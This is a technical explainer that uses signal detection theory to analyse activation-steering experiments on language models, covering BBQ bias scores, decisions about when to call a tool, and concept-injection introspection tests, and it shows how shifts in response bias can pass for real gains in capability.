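| Category | s_AMB | Answering rate | Stereotype share | s_DIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical appearance | 0.420 → 0.071 | 0.92 → 0.82 | 0.73 → 0.54 | +0.066 → −0.005 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.373 → 0.020 | 0.89 → 0.54 | 0.71 → 0.52 | +0.065 → +0.019 |
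| Age | 0.344 → 0.101 | 0.98 → 0.65 | 0.68 → 0.58 | +0.007 → +0.027 |
| Religion | 0.075 → 0.072 | 0.85 → 0.49 | 0.54 → 0.57 | +0.017 → +0.075 |

For Age, if the stereotype share had stayed at 0.68, the lower answering rate would have reduced the score only to 0.229. The lower rate therefore accounts for just under half of the fall, and a smaller stereotype share accounts for the rest. For Religion, the model named a person much less often, but a slightly larger share of its remaining answers were stereotyped. The two changes nearly canceled, so the score fell by only 0.003.

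The same calculation attributes less than half of the fall to the answering rate in nine of the 11 categories, all except religion and sexual orientation. The drop in answering was widespread, but it doesn't explain most of the apparent improvement. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern across 99 combinations of settings, where the answering rate accounted for a median of 4% of the change in how often the model chose the stereotyped option. In 17% of the combinations, it accounted for more than half. They describe the main setting as a stress test, not a typical case.

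The disambiguated score, which is not multiplied by the answering rate, fell in only eight of the 11 categories, and its average across all 11 fell by 0.020. In four of those eight, the score was already negative and moved further from zero, so the model's answers leaned further against the stereotype. The score rose for Age and Religion, but neither rise exceeds about one standard error if the two runs are treated as independent.

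Random vectors of the same length served as a control. On Age, they changed the rate of stereotyped choices by an average of 0.002, while the real vector lowered it by 0.030. On Religion, the real vector's effect was indistinguishable from that of the random vectors. Another control used no steering and instead added an instruction about abstaining to the prompt, which raised the share of "unknown" answers on ambiguous Age items from 2.1% to 23.4%.

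### "Unknown" as a wrong answer

If steering helped a model recognize missing information, the model would answer "unknown" more often on ambiguous items and no more often on disambiguated ones. Li and colleagues checked 250 items of each kind in each of six categories. Steering changed the model's answer to "unknown" on 23.1% of the ambiguous items and on 20.8% of the disambiguated items, where that answer is wrong.

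The results behind these averages varied widely by category. Religion and gender identity accounted for 290 of the 312 wrong changes. In religion, steering moved 83.2% of the disambiguated items to "unknown" and left only 8.4% correct. In the other four categories, it moved at most 4.4%.

Signal detection theory can describe this if ambiguous items are the signal and "unknown" is the response. On the full set of Age items, the hit rate rose from 2.1% to 34.8% and the false-alarm rate from 0% to 9.4%. With the log-linear correction, the criterion c fell from about 2.7 to 0.9 and d′ from about 1.4 to 0.9. The model became much more likely to answer "unknown", but nothing suggests that it became better at recognizing ambiguity, although the first d′ is imprecise because it depends on a false-alarm rate of zero.

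Steering changed the model's capability as well as its response bias. It made the model worse at reading the disambiguated Age items, where accuracy fell from 65.4% to 47.5%. Wrong "unknown" answers can explain at most 9.4 points of that loss. When the model still named a person, its accuracy dropped from 65% to 52%, close to a coin toss.

Even so, an evaluator who averaged the two kinds of item would report an improvement. With equal numbers of each, overall accuracy on Age rises from 33.8% to 41.2%, because the gain on ambiguous items is larger than the loss on the others. A model that answered "unknown" to every item would score 50%.

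This makes some published gains hard to interpret. *Shifting Perspectives* (Siddique, Khalid and colleagues, 2025) reports that steering raised Mistral 7B's BBQ accuracy by an average of 12.8 points, but its accuracy figure for each category combines both kinds of item. In its example of a successful change, the answer moves from a named driver to "Can't answer". The steered model scored 67.3% on Age, which is too high for a model that says "unknown" equally often on both kinds of item, so it must have distinguished them to some extent. However, it may have been able to do so before steering.

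Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) found that strengthening a "neutrality" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet lowered BBQ bias scores in all nine categories tested, possibly with a slight loss of BBQ accuracy. More "unknown" answers could produce both changes, but the published scores don't establish that this happened. Reporting accuracy separately for ambiguous and disambiguated items helps test this explanation. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) does so, and finds that two of its methods reduced bias on ambiguous items with little effect on disambiguated accuracy.

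The size of the shift in the Li experiments is uncertain. Steering changed only 4.4% of the ambiguous Age items to "unknown" in the 250-item sample, but the share of "unknown" answers rose by 33 points on the full set. Li and colleagues describe the intervention as the same in both cases. The size of the shift also depends on the scoring rule. They chose the option whose text had the highest average log-probability per token. On a sample of 600 items, the share of "unknown" answers rose by 20 points under this rule, by 2 points when they summed the log-probabilities instead, and not at all when they used only each option's first token.

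### Which items the model still answers

The disambiguated score avoids the answering-rate factor by leaving out "unknown" answers. But steering changes which items the model answers, so the scores before and after steering are computed on different sets of items.

Suppose two templates have 50 items each, and the model's answers are 50% stereotyped on the first and 70% on the second. Overall, 60% are stereotyped, so s_DIS is 0.20. Steering then makes the model say "unknown" on 40 items from the first template without affecting any other answer. The ten remaining answers from that template are still evenly split. Of the 60 answers left across both templates, 40 are stereotyped, so s_DIS rises to 0.33. The model now looks more prejudiced, though it hasn't switched its choice from one person to the other on any item.

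Reweighting can correct this. The evaluator computes the steered score within each template, then averages these scores using each template's share of the answers before steering. In the example, each template gets half the weight and the score returns to 0.20. In one of Li and colleagues' samples, the score rose from 0.029 to 0.115 after steering, but reweighting reduced the steered score to 0.068. The changed mix of templates therefore explained about 55% of the rise. These figures are imprecise, since the uncorrected steered score ranged from −0.30 to +0.31 over 100 resamples of the items.

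Reweighting by template can't correct for selection within a template. If steering mainly removes answers that went against the stereotype, the remaining answers will be more stereotyped in every template, however the templates are weighted. And if the steered model answers "unknown" to every item from a template, there are no answers left to reweight.

Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr (2026), in *Bias Similarity Measurement*, found this kind of selection when they compared models before and after instruction tuning. The tuned LLaMA 3.2 3B answered "unknown" to many ambiguous items on which the base model had named a person, disproportionately those where the base model's answer went against the stereotype. Some other answers switched from one person to the other, more often toward the stereotype than away from it. The average score on ambiguous items rose from 0.12 to 0.16 even though the model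 abstained more.

An evaluator can avoid the selection problem by comparing the model's scores for the two people on every item, including those where "unknown" scores highest. One disambiguated item asks which of two friends is a religious extremist. Before steering, Qwen2.5-7B favored "the Muslim friend" over "the Buddhist friend" by 2.6 nats per token. After steering, it favored the Buddhist friend by 2.5, but "Not known" scored higher than either. BBQ's score therefore excludes this item after steering, even though the preference that the score is meant to measure reversed.

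Li and colleagues ran this kind of forced comparison in all 11 categories. They classify the resulting shift as benign in nine, harmful for race and ethnicity, and not significant for age. So steering changed the model's preferences as well as its readiness to answer.

Forcing a choice can also reveal stereotypes that stay hidden when a model can abstain. Jeong and colleagues compared BBQ with UnQover, which offers only the two people as answers. GPT-4o mini often abstained on BBQ's gender items but leaned toward women on UnQover's. Several smaller models that looked neutral on BBQ gave stereotyped answers when "unknown" wasn't available.

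### A model that kept answering

Llama-3.2-3B responded differently to the same method. Its share of "unknown" answers rose by less than three points in five of the six categories tested and by 13 points in the sixth, gender identity. The disambiguated score fell in all six, by 0.09 to 0.46. Outside gender identity, steering therefore changed the model's preference with little effect on how often it answered.

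The score fell in all six categories, but this wasn't necessarily an improvement, because in five of them it ended further from zero than it began. In one category it went from +0.083 to −0.381, so a slight lean toward the stereotype became a strong lean against it.

Li and colleagues say that Llama's ambiguous score didn't change because its answering rate didn't. But by their own formula, the score at a fixed answering rate still depends on the stereotype share, so the share on ambiguous items can't have changed either. If the reported scores are right, steering affected Llama's preferences mainly when the text identified the correct person.

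In StereoSet, which has no "unknown" option, a model chooses among a stereotyped sentence, one that goes against the stereotype and an irrelevant one. Across four models, steering changed the rate of choosing a relevant sentence by at most 1.6 points. Steering evidently doesn't move answers to an irrelevant option the way it moves them to "can't be determined".

### A direction built from gradients

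Li and colleagues also designed a steering direction meant to change the preference without changing the answering rate. They call the method Gradient-Constrained Direction Design, or GCD. It uses the gradient of each option's logit, which is the direction in which a small change to the activations raises that logit fastest. The method has four steps:

1. On half of the question templates, compute the average gradients for the stereotyped option, the option against the stereotype and the "unknown" option.
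2. Subtract the first from the second. The result is the direction that most favors the answer against the stereotype over the stereotyped one.
3. Remove from this direction any component along the "unknown" gradient, so that a small step along it leaves the average "unknown" logit unchanged.
4. Subtract the activations' component along the final direction, as with the original vector.

The constraint in step 3 holds only for small changes, so steering at full strength can still alter the "unknown" logit. The model's choice also depends on the logits for the two people. The method also doesn't guarantee a shift away from the stereotype, because the effect of step 4 depends on the sign of the component it subtracts.

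On held-out templates from all 11 categories, with Qwen2.5-7B and α = 8, the results were as follows. The MMLU figures come from a separate comparison using directions built on Age items:

| | Unsteered | Original vector | GCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in "unknown" answers, points | – | +7.1 | −0.5 |
| Accuracy on disambiguated items | 48.3% | 45.8% | 49.3% |
| Average preference term | – | −0.004 | −0.016 |
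| MMLU accuracy | 54.5% | 42.5% | 53.8% |

The preference term is the change in the stereotype share multiplied by the steered answering rate, so a negative value means fewer stereotyped answers. GCD's average is four times as large as the original vector's, but only because the original vector's effects canceled between categories, ranging from −0.160 for disability to +0.283 for socioeconomic status. The original vector had the more negative term in six of the 11 categories, and gender identity alone accounted for two-thirds of GCD's net effect. GCD's advantage is that it rarely increased stereotyped answers by much and did little damage to the model. Part of this advantage may exist because GCD disturbs the model less, since a direction with almost no effect would also leave the answering rate unchanged.

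An ablation, which reruns a method with one part altered, showed that the constraint wasn't responsible for the steadier answering rate. On Age items, Li and colleagues replaced the "unknown" gradient in step 3 with the gradient for each of the other two options in turn, and then dropped the step. GCD and all three variants lowered the share of "unknown" answers by 0.9 points, while the original vector raised it by 2.9. The preference term was −0.031 for GCD and both alternative constraints, and −0.025 with no constraint. The improvement came from building the direction from the options' gradients instead of from average activations. On these items, though, the original vector had a much larger preference term, −0.132.

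On Llama-3.2-3B, where the original vector had little effect on the answering rate, GCD removed the useful effect of the steering. The share of "unknown" answers stayed almost constant, but the average preference term rose from −0.050 with the original vector to +0.012 with GCD.

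## Tool-use decisions: steering that moves the criterion and training that moves sensitivity

A language model working as an agent can check a flight or run code by calling a tool, a function the developer lists in the prompt. Before choosing a tool, the model has to decide whether to call one at all. Some models call tools too often and others too rarely, and steering can shift this response bias in either direction.

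*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) tests this decision with 3,652 requests. For each one, the model can call a tool, ask for missing information, say that it can't help, or answer directly. Calling a tool is right for 1,295 of them. In the others, the user has left out a detail that the tool needs, or no listed tool fits.

In tool-use decisions, a hit is a tool call that the request needs, and a false alarm is a tool call that it doesn't need. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, whose accuracies, averaged over requests that need a tool and requests that don't, are 65% and 64%. Gemma rarely calls a tool, even when it should, while Phi calls one on most requests. Gemma therefore needs to call tools more often and Phi less often, which their average accuracies don't show.

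### Steering against unnecessary calls

Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, steered six small models that called tools too often. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many separate features, to find features that were active before tool calls and others that were active before requests for information. The difference between the average activations of the two groups gave a margin, m, for each prompt. They then fitted

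P(call) = σ(βm + β₀)

where σ is the logistic function. The offset β₀ was positive in all six models, so they leaned toward calling even when the two groups of features were equally active. Qwen3.5-4B, for example, had an 89% chance of calling at m = 0. Shi and colleagues added a steering vector designed to shift every margin by −β₀/β, which would cancel the offset.

They report accuracy separately for requests that need a call and requests that lack a detail, so d′ and c can be calculated:

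| | Calls when it should | Calls when it shouldn't | d′ | c | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.0% → 91.8% | 62.2% → 48.9% | 1.44 → 1.42 | −1.03 → −0.68 | 69.8% → 73.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.5% → 91.7% | 62.4% → 45.4% | 1.49 → 1.50 | −1.06 → −0.64 | 69.9% → 75.0% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 91.7% → 86.7% | 65.4% → 54.1% | 0.99 → 1.01 | −0.89 → −0.61 | 66.0% → 68.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 92.0% → 89.9% | 58.3% → 54.2% | 1.19 → 1.17 | −0.81 → −0.69 | 69.3% → 70.1% |

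Accuracy rose by up to 5 points, but d′ changed by no more than 0.03. The models had only become less likely to call tools. The method did not help the two Gemma models, which called a tool on nearly every request.

An instruction to ask for missing details before acting had a much stronger effect. In Ministral-3-8B, it cut correct calls from 92% to 36% and wrong calls from 58% to 13%. The criterion moved from −0.81 to +0.75, past its optimum, and accuracy fell by 10 points. Gupta and Tanwisuth likewise found that clearer system prompts made models more likely to refuse, with no reliable gain in sensitivity.

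The offset that Shi and colleagues measured can't be compared between models because it describes a margin built from each model's own activations. The margin at which a model is undecided differs by several orders of magnitude between model families. Comparing criteria across models requires a scale of evidence that doesn't depend on the model.

### Evidence computed by rule

Dong and colleagues built such a scale from questions about everyday tools, in a test called FLIPACT. Each question describes the state of something, gives the goal of returning it to normal, and asks whether using a particular tool is a wise choice. The state is a whole number v, with 0 as normal. The tool changes v by one to three steps, up or down, and the evidence for using it is how much closer it brings the state to normal:

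ΔU = |v| − |v + change|

The correct answer is "Yes" if ΔU is above zero. For a person's body temperature, the rule gives these answers:

| Person is | Tool | v before | v after | ΔU | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly cold | Blanket | −1 | 0 | +1 | Yes |
| Slightly cold | Ice bath | −1 | −3 | −2 | No |
| Very hot | Ice bath | +2 | 0 | +2 | Yes |
| Very hot | Blanket | +2 | +3 | −1 | No |
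| Slightly hot | Ice bath | +1 | −1 | 0 | No |

The first four rows use the same two tools in two opposite states. The right answer flips with the state, so information about what a blanket does isn't enough to choose correctly. The last row is an overshoot, where the tool works in the right direction but is too strong.

The main set has 1,880 questions, split evenly between "Yes" and "No" answers within each situation. A classifier trained on the wording alone did no better than chance on new situations and tools (AUC 0.498). Language models annotated each tool's direction and strength, and the rule computed the answers. When a model from another family re-rated the strength of 150 tools, it matched the original rating exactly for 67% of them and was never more than one step off. Dong and colleagues simulated errors at this rate and found they would make models look readier to act, so such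 errors can't explain the reluctance described below.

They then fitted a curve to each model's answers:

P(Yes) = σ(a(ΔU − τ))

The slope a is the sensitivity, which measures how strongly the answers depend on the evidence ΔU. The crossing point τ is the criterion, the value of ΔU at which the fitted chance of "Yes" is 50%. For a model with a = 0.5 and τ = +2, the chance of "Yes" is 50% at ΔU = +2 and 12% at ΔU = −2. Moving τ to 0 raises both, to 73% and 27%. Doubling a as well moves the two chances further apart, to 88% and 12%.

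On an ordinary benchmark, the midpoint from which c is measured depends on the benchmark's items. On FLIPACT, every model is given the same questions, and zero always marks the point where the tool stops being useful. A positive τ therefore means, for any model, that the model outputs "Yes" less often than the rule warrants.

Dong and colleagues fitted 44 open-weight models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Sensitivity usually rose with size within a family, for example from 0.34 in Qwen3-4B to 0.58 in Qwen3-32B. Across 18 models, it correlated at about 0.7 with d′ on three other tests of when to act, including When2Call. It did not correlate with d′ on When2Tool. That benchmark, from *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), contrasts tasks that models can mostly solve alone with tasks that almost always need a tool.

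When models answered without reasoning, the criterion was positive in 18 of the 21 for which Dong and colleagues could estimate it well. Model size did not determine the criterion, since two releases of Mistral-Small, both with 24 billion parameters, had criteria of +2.18 and −1.10.

Reasoning raised *a* significantly only in models with 4 billion parameters or fewer. Qwen3.5-4B, for instance, approved of a hotplate for both very cold and very hot food without reasoning, but only for the cold food with reasoning. In several larger models, reasoning mainly reduced reluctance. Qwen3.5-27B's criterion fell from 2.67 to 1.57, while *a* went from 0.57 to 0.53.

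### Reading τ by sign and rank

The exact value of τ means less than the formula suggests, because the models respond to whether the tool helps or harms, not to how much. The median "Yes" rates over the 21 models look more like a step than a smooth curve:

| ΔU | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 14% | 17% | 13% | 40% | 43% | 52% | 46% |

Models accepted overshoots about as often as helpful actions. In nine of the 21 models, the "Yes" rate stays below one half at every level of evidence, so τ comes from where the fitted curve crosses one half rather than from an observed crossing. Dong and colleagues therefore use only τ's sign and its ranking of the models.

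A change in sensitivity can also change τ. They found that τ is almost exactly −0.09 + 3.22 × c/d′, with d′ and c computed from the helpful and harmful actions. For the model in the first worked example, with d′ = 1.28 and c = +0.64, τ is 1.52. Raising d′ to 1.9 without changing c lowers τ to 0.99, although the bias measured by c is the same. An evaluator who uses τ should check that a stayed constant before attributing a change in τ to bias.

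The shared scale also didn't make τ a good predictor of behavior elsewhere. Its correlation with c was close to zero on When2Call and on QuestBench, which asks whether a problem contains enough information to solve. This may be partly because c depends on which answers are available. JEV, a commercial model that returns the probability that a statement is true instead of writing text, had a c of −1.15 on When2Call when it judged only whether to call a tool, and +0.02 when it could also choose to ask a question or decline.

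### Reversed wordings

A model may say "No" because it demands strong evidence before acting or because it favors the word "No". As in Huang's flip pairs, reversing the question separates the two. Dong and colleagues asked 16 models the original question and three reversed versions, such as whether using the tool would be a mistake. "No" then means that the person should use the tool. After recoding the answers so that both fits describe the chance of endorsing the action, they write

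τ (original) = τ_d + b

τ (reversed) = τ_d − b

Here τ_d is the threshold on the evidence and b is the preference for "No". (Huang's b had the opposite sign, with positive values for "yes".) Half the sum of the two criteria gives τ_d and half the difference gives b:

| | τ, original | τ, reversed | τ_d | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | +3.4 | −2.7 | +0.3 | +3.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | +2.5 | +4.4 | +3.4 | −1.0 |

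Qwen3.5-9B mostly answered "No" both when asked if the action was wise and when asked if it was a mistake, so its apparent caution was almost entirely a preference for the word. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* found a similar lean toward "no" in English. Gemma-3-27B usually said that the action was not wise and that it was a mistake, so its reluctance concerned the action itself. For values of τ beyond 3, only the sign is reliable, because they lie outside the range of the evidence.

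Three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B had b between +3 and +4 and τ_d within one unit of zero. The other 12 models remained reluctant after the correction. JEV has no answer word to prefer, and its b was close to zero, but it was also reluctant, with a τ of +1.35.

### Steering five models toward calling

To change the criterion, Dong and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict a model's own "Yes" and "No" answers on FLIPACT from its activations. They used the probe's direction as a steering vector, added it about 60% of the way through the model, and tested the steered model on 600 When2Call requests, half of which needed a tool.

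| | Call rate | c | Accuracy change, points | At least 3 times the effect of control directions | Shift held on new requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56% → 60% | −0.18 → −0.32 | −2.2 | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 47% → 50% | +0.10 → +0.01 | +0.5 | No | Yes |
| gemma-2-9b | 24% → 29% | +0.78 → +0.59 | +0.2 | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral-24B | 37% → 55% | +0.39 → −0.13 | −3.2 | Yes | Yes |
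| phi-4 | 57% → 59% | −0.30 → −0.33 | −3.8 | No | No |

Mistral-24B, the first of the two Mistral-Small releases, changed the most. Steering raised its call rate by 18 points. It had been reluctant to call tools and became slightly too ready to.

If d′ had stayed the same, moving Mistral's criterion from +0.39 to −0.13 should have raised accuracy by about one point, because half of the requests needed a call and −0.13 is closer to the neutral value of zero. Instead, accuracy fell by 3.2 points. The published figures imply that the hit rate rose from about 57% to 72% and the false-alarm rate from about 17% to 38%, so d′ fell by roughly a fifth. Steering mainly moved Mistral's criterion, but it also appears to have reduced sensitivity.

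Dong and colleagues' method for choosing the steering strength allowed for such a loss. They tried a range of strengths, kept those at which d′ on When2Call stayed within 25% of its original value, and chose the one with the lowest c. This excluded strengths that lowered d′ further, so the fairly stable d′ in this experiment is partly a selection effect. On two other benchmarks, no strength kept Mistral's d′ within the limit.

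The table's main figures also come from the 600 requests used to choose the steering strength. To check for overfitting, Dong and colleagues split the requests in half 20 times, each time choosing the strength on one half and measuring the shift on the other. The shift in c persisted on the held-out halves in four models but not in phi-4.

They also compared each steering vector with two random vectors and one perpendicular to it, all of the same length. In Qwen3-8B, gemma-2-9b and Mistral-24B, the steering vector produced a larger shift than these controls, and more than two-thirds of the effect remained after directions associated with refusal, sycophancy and general engagement were removed. Qwen3.5-27B's shift was no larger than the controls produced. Of the 16 models tested, 11 moved significantly toward calling tools, but only four passed both kinds of control.

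*FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) reports a similar mixture in a vision-language model that judged 65 earthquake-damaged buildings. Steering with a "fear" direction lowered the criterion c by 1.52 and sensitivity d′ by 0.49, while random directions had no significant effect.

### Students trained to copy a steered model

Stronger evidence comes from training the shift into the weights and testing it on benchmarks that were not used to choose the steering strength. Dong and colleagues did this by distillation, which trains one model (the student) to reproduce the output of another (the teacher). The teacher was the same model as the student, but with steering switched on. The student learned to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on half of the FLIPACT questions. Dong and colleagues then tested it without steering on the other half, which shared no tools or situations with the first.

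The four trained students were Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B and Mistral-24B. In all four, the criterion moved toward acting, by 1.0 to 4.4 units, though the change in Gemma was slightly less than twice its standard error. Sensitivity (*a*) did not change significantly in any of them. An equivalence test ruled out changes in *a* larger than 0.12 for Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma but was inconclusive for the other two.

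In all 354 test-half pairs of questions about the same tool in opposite states, distillation raised Qwen3-8B's margin for "Yes" on both questions. The question on which "Yes" was correct had the higher margin in 69% of pairs before training and in 68% to 69% afterward. Of the 189 pairs on which the original model said "No" to both questions, the distilled model answered both correctly in 50 and said "Yes" to both in 98.

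Students trained on a teacher with a random steering vector barely changed, but this was a weak control because random vectors disturbed the margins 8 to 40 times less than real ones of the same length. Dong and colleagues therefore strengthened two random vectors for each model to try to match the real disturbance. Four of the eight strengthened vectors left τ about where it was, and the other four made the model give the same answer to every question. None moved the criterion toward acting while leaving sensitivity intact.

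They then tested the students on six other benchmarks: When2Call, When2Tool, QuestBench, ACPBench (whether a planned action is possible), CaT-Bench (whether one recipe step must come before another) and BFCL-miss-func (whether a model still tries to call a function that has been removed from the list). In all 23 combinations of student and benchmark that they could score, c moved toward acting. On the five benchmarks with usable margins, every change in AUC was equivalent to zero within ±0.02.

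In one case, d′ alone would have wrongly indicated a large gain in capability. On QuestBench, Qwen3-8B's d′ rose by 0.72 after distillation, but its AUC fell by 0.012. The two margin distributions had unequal widths (z-ROC slope 1.42), so the change in c (−1.97) was enough to raise d′.

Accuracy rose or fell according to where the student's criterion had started. It rose in all ten combinations where the student had been reluctant. In the 13 where it had already been too ready to act, accuracy fell or showed no clear change. These examples cover the range:

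| Student and benchmark | c before distillation | Accuracy change, points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, QuestBench | +0.91 | +6.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ACPBench | +0.65 | +5.2 |
| Mistral-24B, When2Call | −0.04 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, CaT-Bench | −1.13 | −4.2 |
| Mistral-24B, When2Tool | −1.44 | −9.5 |

Distillation improved all but one result on QuestBench and ACPBench but lowered every student's accuracy on CaT-Bench, so an evaluator who tested only on the first two would have missed the decline.

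### Training on the correct answers

Dong and colleagues also trained the same four models on the answers computed by the rule. Unlike a steered teacher, these labels contain information about which actions are warranted. The table compares the two kinds of training on the test half of FLIPACT, with accuracy changes in points:

| | Distilled: a | Distilled: τ | Distilled: accuracy | Labels: a | Labels: τ | Labels: accuracy |
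|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +0.09 | −4.44 | +3.3 | +0.63 | −2.35 | +17.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −0.01 | −1.02 | +4.5 | +0.48 | −1.69 | +17.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −0.02 | −1.86 | +1.4 | +1.19 | −2.57 | +23.8 |
| Mistral-24B | −0.17 | −3.29 | +3.6 | +0.57 | −3.39 | +20.6 |

Training on labels raised sensitivity in every model and brought τ close to zero. When Dong and colleagues shuffled the labels among similar questions, accuracy fell, so practice with the format can't explain the gain. Part of the gain may come from learning how the rule treats overshoots. Overshoots make up one-eighth of the questions, and the median model had wrongly accepted 40% of them, so correcting all those errors would add about 5 points of accuracy. Most of the gain must have come from other questions.

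The improvement did not carry over to other benchmarks, where d′ rose for some students and fell for others, and training on shuffled labels produced changes of similar size. The models got better at judging physical tools in FLIPACT's format, including tools they had not trained on, but not at deciding when to act in general. This comparison is incomplete for Mistral-24B because training on one-word answers damaged its free-form writing and made several of its results impossible to score.

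Training directly on tool-calling examples can also change both the criterion and sensitivity. When Ross and colleagues added their labeled examples to the fine-tuning data of a 4-billion-parameter model, its When2Call accuracy rose from 48% to 68%, but its accuracy fell from 58% to 52% on a separate test where a tool call was always right. They attribute the drop to the model becoming too conservative. Training an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer correct replies over incorrect ones worked better, raising accuracy from 36% to 78% on requests with no suitable tool and leaving it at about 62% where a call was right. A rise on one kind of request with no loss on the other is the pattern expected from greater sensitivity.

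### Adding a constant to one answer

The distilled students had become more willing to act, but on a yes/no test this may only mean that they were more inclined to say "Yes". Dong and colleagues checked this by giving them the reversed wordings. After distillation, Qwen3-8B endorsed the action 30 points more often under the original wording but 11 points less often under the reversed ones. Most of the shift reversed with the wording in all four students, so distillation had mainly strengthened their preference for "Yes" on FLIPACT.

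To test whether anything more had carried over to other benchmarks, they trained two more students on an unsteered teacher. This teacher was the original model with a constant added to the logit of "Yes", large enough that it answered "Yes" as often as the steered teacher did. On the four benchmarks with yes/no answers, these students' shift toward acting was at least as large as that of the students trained on steered teachers.

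On When2Call and BFCL-miss-func, which have no "Yes" option, the students of steered teachers moved further. For Gemma-3-12B, the preference for "Yes" had no effect on either benchmark. For Qwen3-8B, it produced about half of the shift on When2Call and three-quarters of the shift on BFCL-miss-func. Distillation from a steered model therefore transferred a little general readiness to act, shifting c by at most 0.07 on When2Call and 0.21 on BFCL-miss-func.

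The same kind of constant is a simple baseline for steering. Always steering the five models toward acting lowered accuracy on 12 of 25 combinations of model and benchmark and clearly raised it on only two. Dong and colleagues then used 50 labeled examples from each benchmark to choose the direction and strength of steering, or not to steer. This clearly raised accuracy on five combinations and lowered it on one, Mistral-24B on When2Call, where d′ fell by 17%.

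They used the same 50 examples to choose a constant to add to the log-odds of one answer. The constant did at least as well as steering on 19 of the 20 combinations where this was possible. For phi-4 on When2Tool, steering raised accuracy by 8.4 points and the constant by 10.7. The exception was gemma-2-9b on the same benchmark, where steering gained 11.3 points and the constant 7.5. The count of 19 somewhat overstates the evidence, because neither method produced a clear gain on 14 of the 20 combinations.

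Adding a constant to an answer token's score moves only the criterion, so a gain from steering that this baseline can match is not evidence of greater sensitivity. The baseline cannot be used on BFCL-miss-func, because the model replies in free text and there is no answer token to adjust. Steering raised the accuracy of phi-4 and Mistral-24B by almost 5 points each on that benchmark.

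## Detecting an injected concept: when the steering is itself the signal

In concept injection, unlike in the earlier cases, the test question is about the steering itself. The researcher adds a vector for a concept, such as bread, to a model's activations and asks the model whether it detects an injected "thought". A "yes" is a hit if a concept was injected and a false alarm if not.

Lindsey (2026) ran this experiment on Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. The vector for a word was the model's activations when asked to talk about that word, minus its average activations for other words. Claude Opus 4.1 gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. With an injection at the best layer and strength, it succeeded on about 20% of trials. To count as a success, an answer had to be coherent, name the concept, and report an injected thought before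 mentioning the concept. If the 20% represents 10 successes in 50 trials, the log-linear rule gives a d′ of about 1.8.

### When injection itself makes "yes" likelier

A bias normally affects signal and noise trials alike, but in concept injection the researcher steers the model only on signal trials. If the vector raises the logit of "yes" regardless of the question, it does so only on trials where "yes" is correct. Hits then rise while false alarms stay near zero, so the bias inflates d′.

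Suppose the margins for "yes" over "no" have a standard deviation of 1 on each question, and the injection adds 2.5 to all of them:

| Question | Mean margin, without → with injection | "Yes" rate, without → with injection |
|---|---|---|
| Do you detect an injected thought? | −3 → −0.5 | 0.1% → 31% |
| Do you have hands? | −3 → −0.5 | 0.1% → 31% |
| Can humans breathe underwater? | −8 → −5.5 | 0% → 0% |

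This model has a d′ of 2.5 on the injection question, exactly the size of the push, even though it detects nothing. A bias normally leaves the AUC unchanged, but here the AUC rises to 0.96 because only the signal trials get the push.

Asking a control question about hands under the same injection reveals that steering pushes the model toward "yes". A question about breathing underwater can't reveal this push through the model's answer, because the margin of "yes" over "no" starts so far below zero that the answer stays "no". A control question therefore needs a starting margin close to that of the question about the injection, unless the evaluator records the margins themselves.

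### Control questions

Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions that it normally answers with "no", and the rate of "yes" did not rise. This rules out a bias toward "yes" strong enough to overturn firm answers, but not a weaker one. A weaker bias could show up more easily on another prompt, which asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual. Injection raised the rate of "yes" on that prompt from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of the 50 answers suggested any awareness of the injected concept.

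Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, read the probability of "yes" directly from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They steered the model only during the first exchange of a conversation and removed the vector before asking about it, so any effect had to come from stored activations. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might detect such a change, injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.8% to 39.9%. They compared this with the shifts on 34 control questions:

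| Kind of question | Probability of "yes" before injection | Largest shift, points |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed answer, "yes" or "no" | Near 100% or 0% | Under 0.2 |
| No clear answer | About 50% | 8.0 |
| Confusing, with "no" correct | Unreliable | 25.8 |
| Was a concept injected? | 0.8% | 39.1 |

The tiny shifts on fixed-answer questions are weak evidence against a uniform push toward "yes". A rise from 0.8% to 39.9% is about 4.4 nats in log-odds, and the same log-odds shift would take a question at 0.001% to only 0.08%. Questions with no clear answer are a better test. If each starts near 50%, a push of 4.4 nats would take it to almost 99%, so a uniform push can't explain the result.

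Another possible explanation is that injection makes "yes" more likely wherever the model is unsure that the answer is "no". Under several prompts, injection shifted answers to the confusing questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, more than answers to the injection question. The effect also depended heavily on the prompt. Without the document, injection raised "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%, and when a poetic text replaced the document, injection lowered "yes" from 47%.

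Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B with 821 concepts, using control questions that closely resembled the real one. Neither model gave a false alarm, but with only 30 and 50 trials, the true rates could be as high as about 10% and 6%. Plain factual and personal questions showed little general bias toward "yes". Of the 18 questions that Qwen answered with "no" before steering, 17 stayed below 3% "yes" under steering. The exception, which asked whether the model had a special interest in fruits, reached 22.7%.

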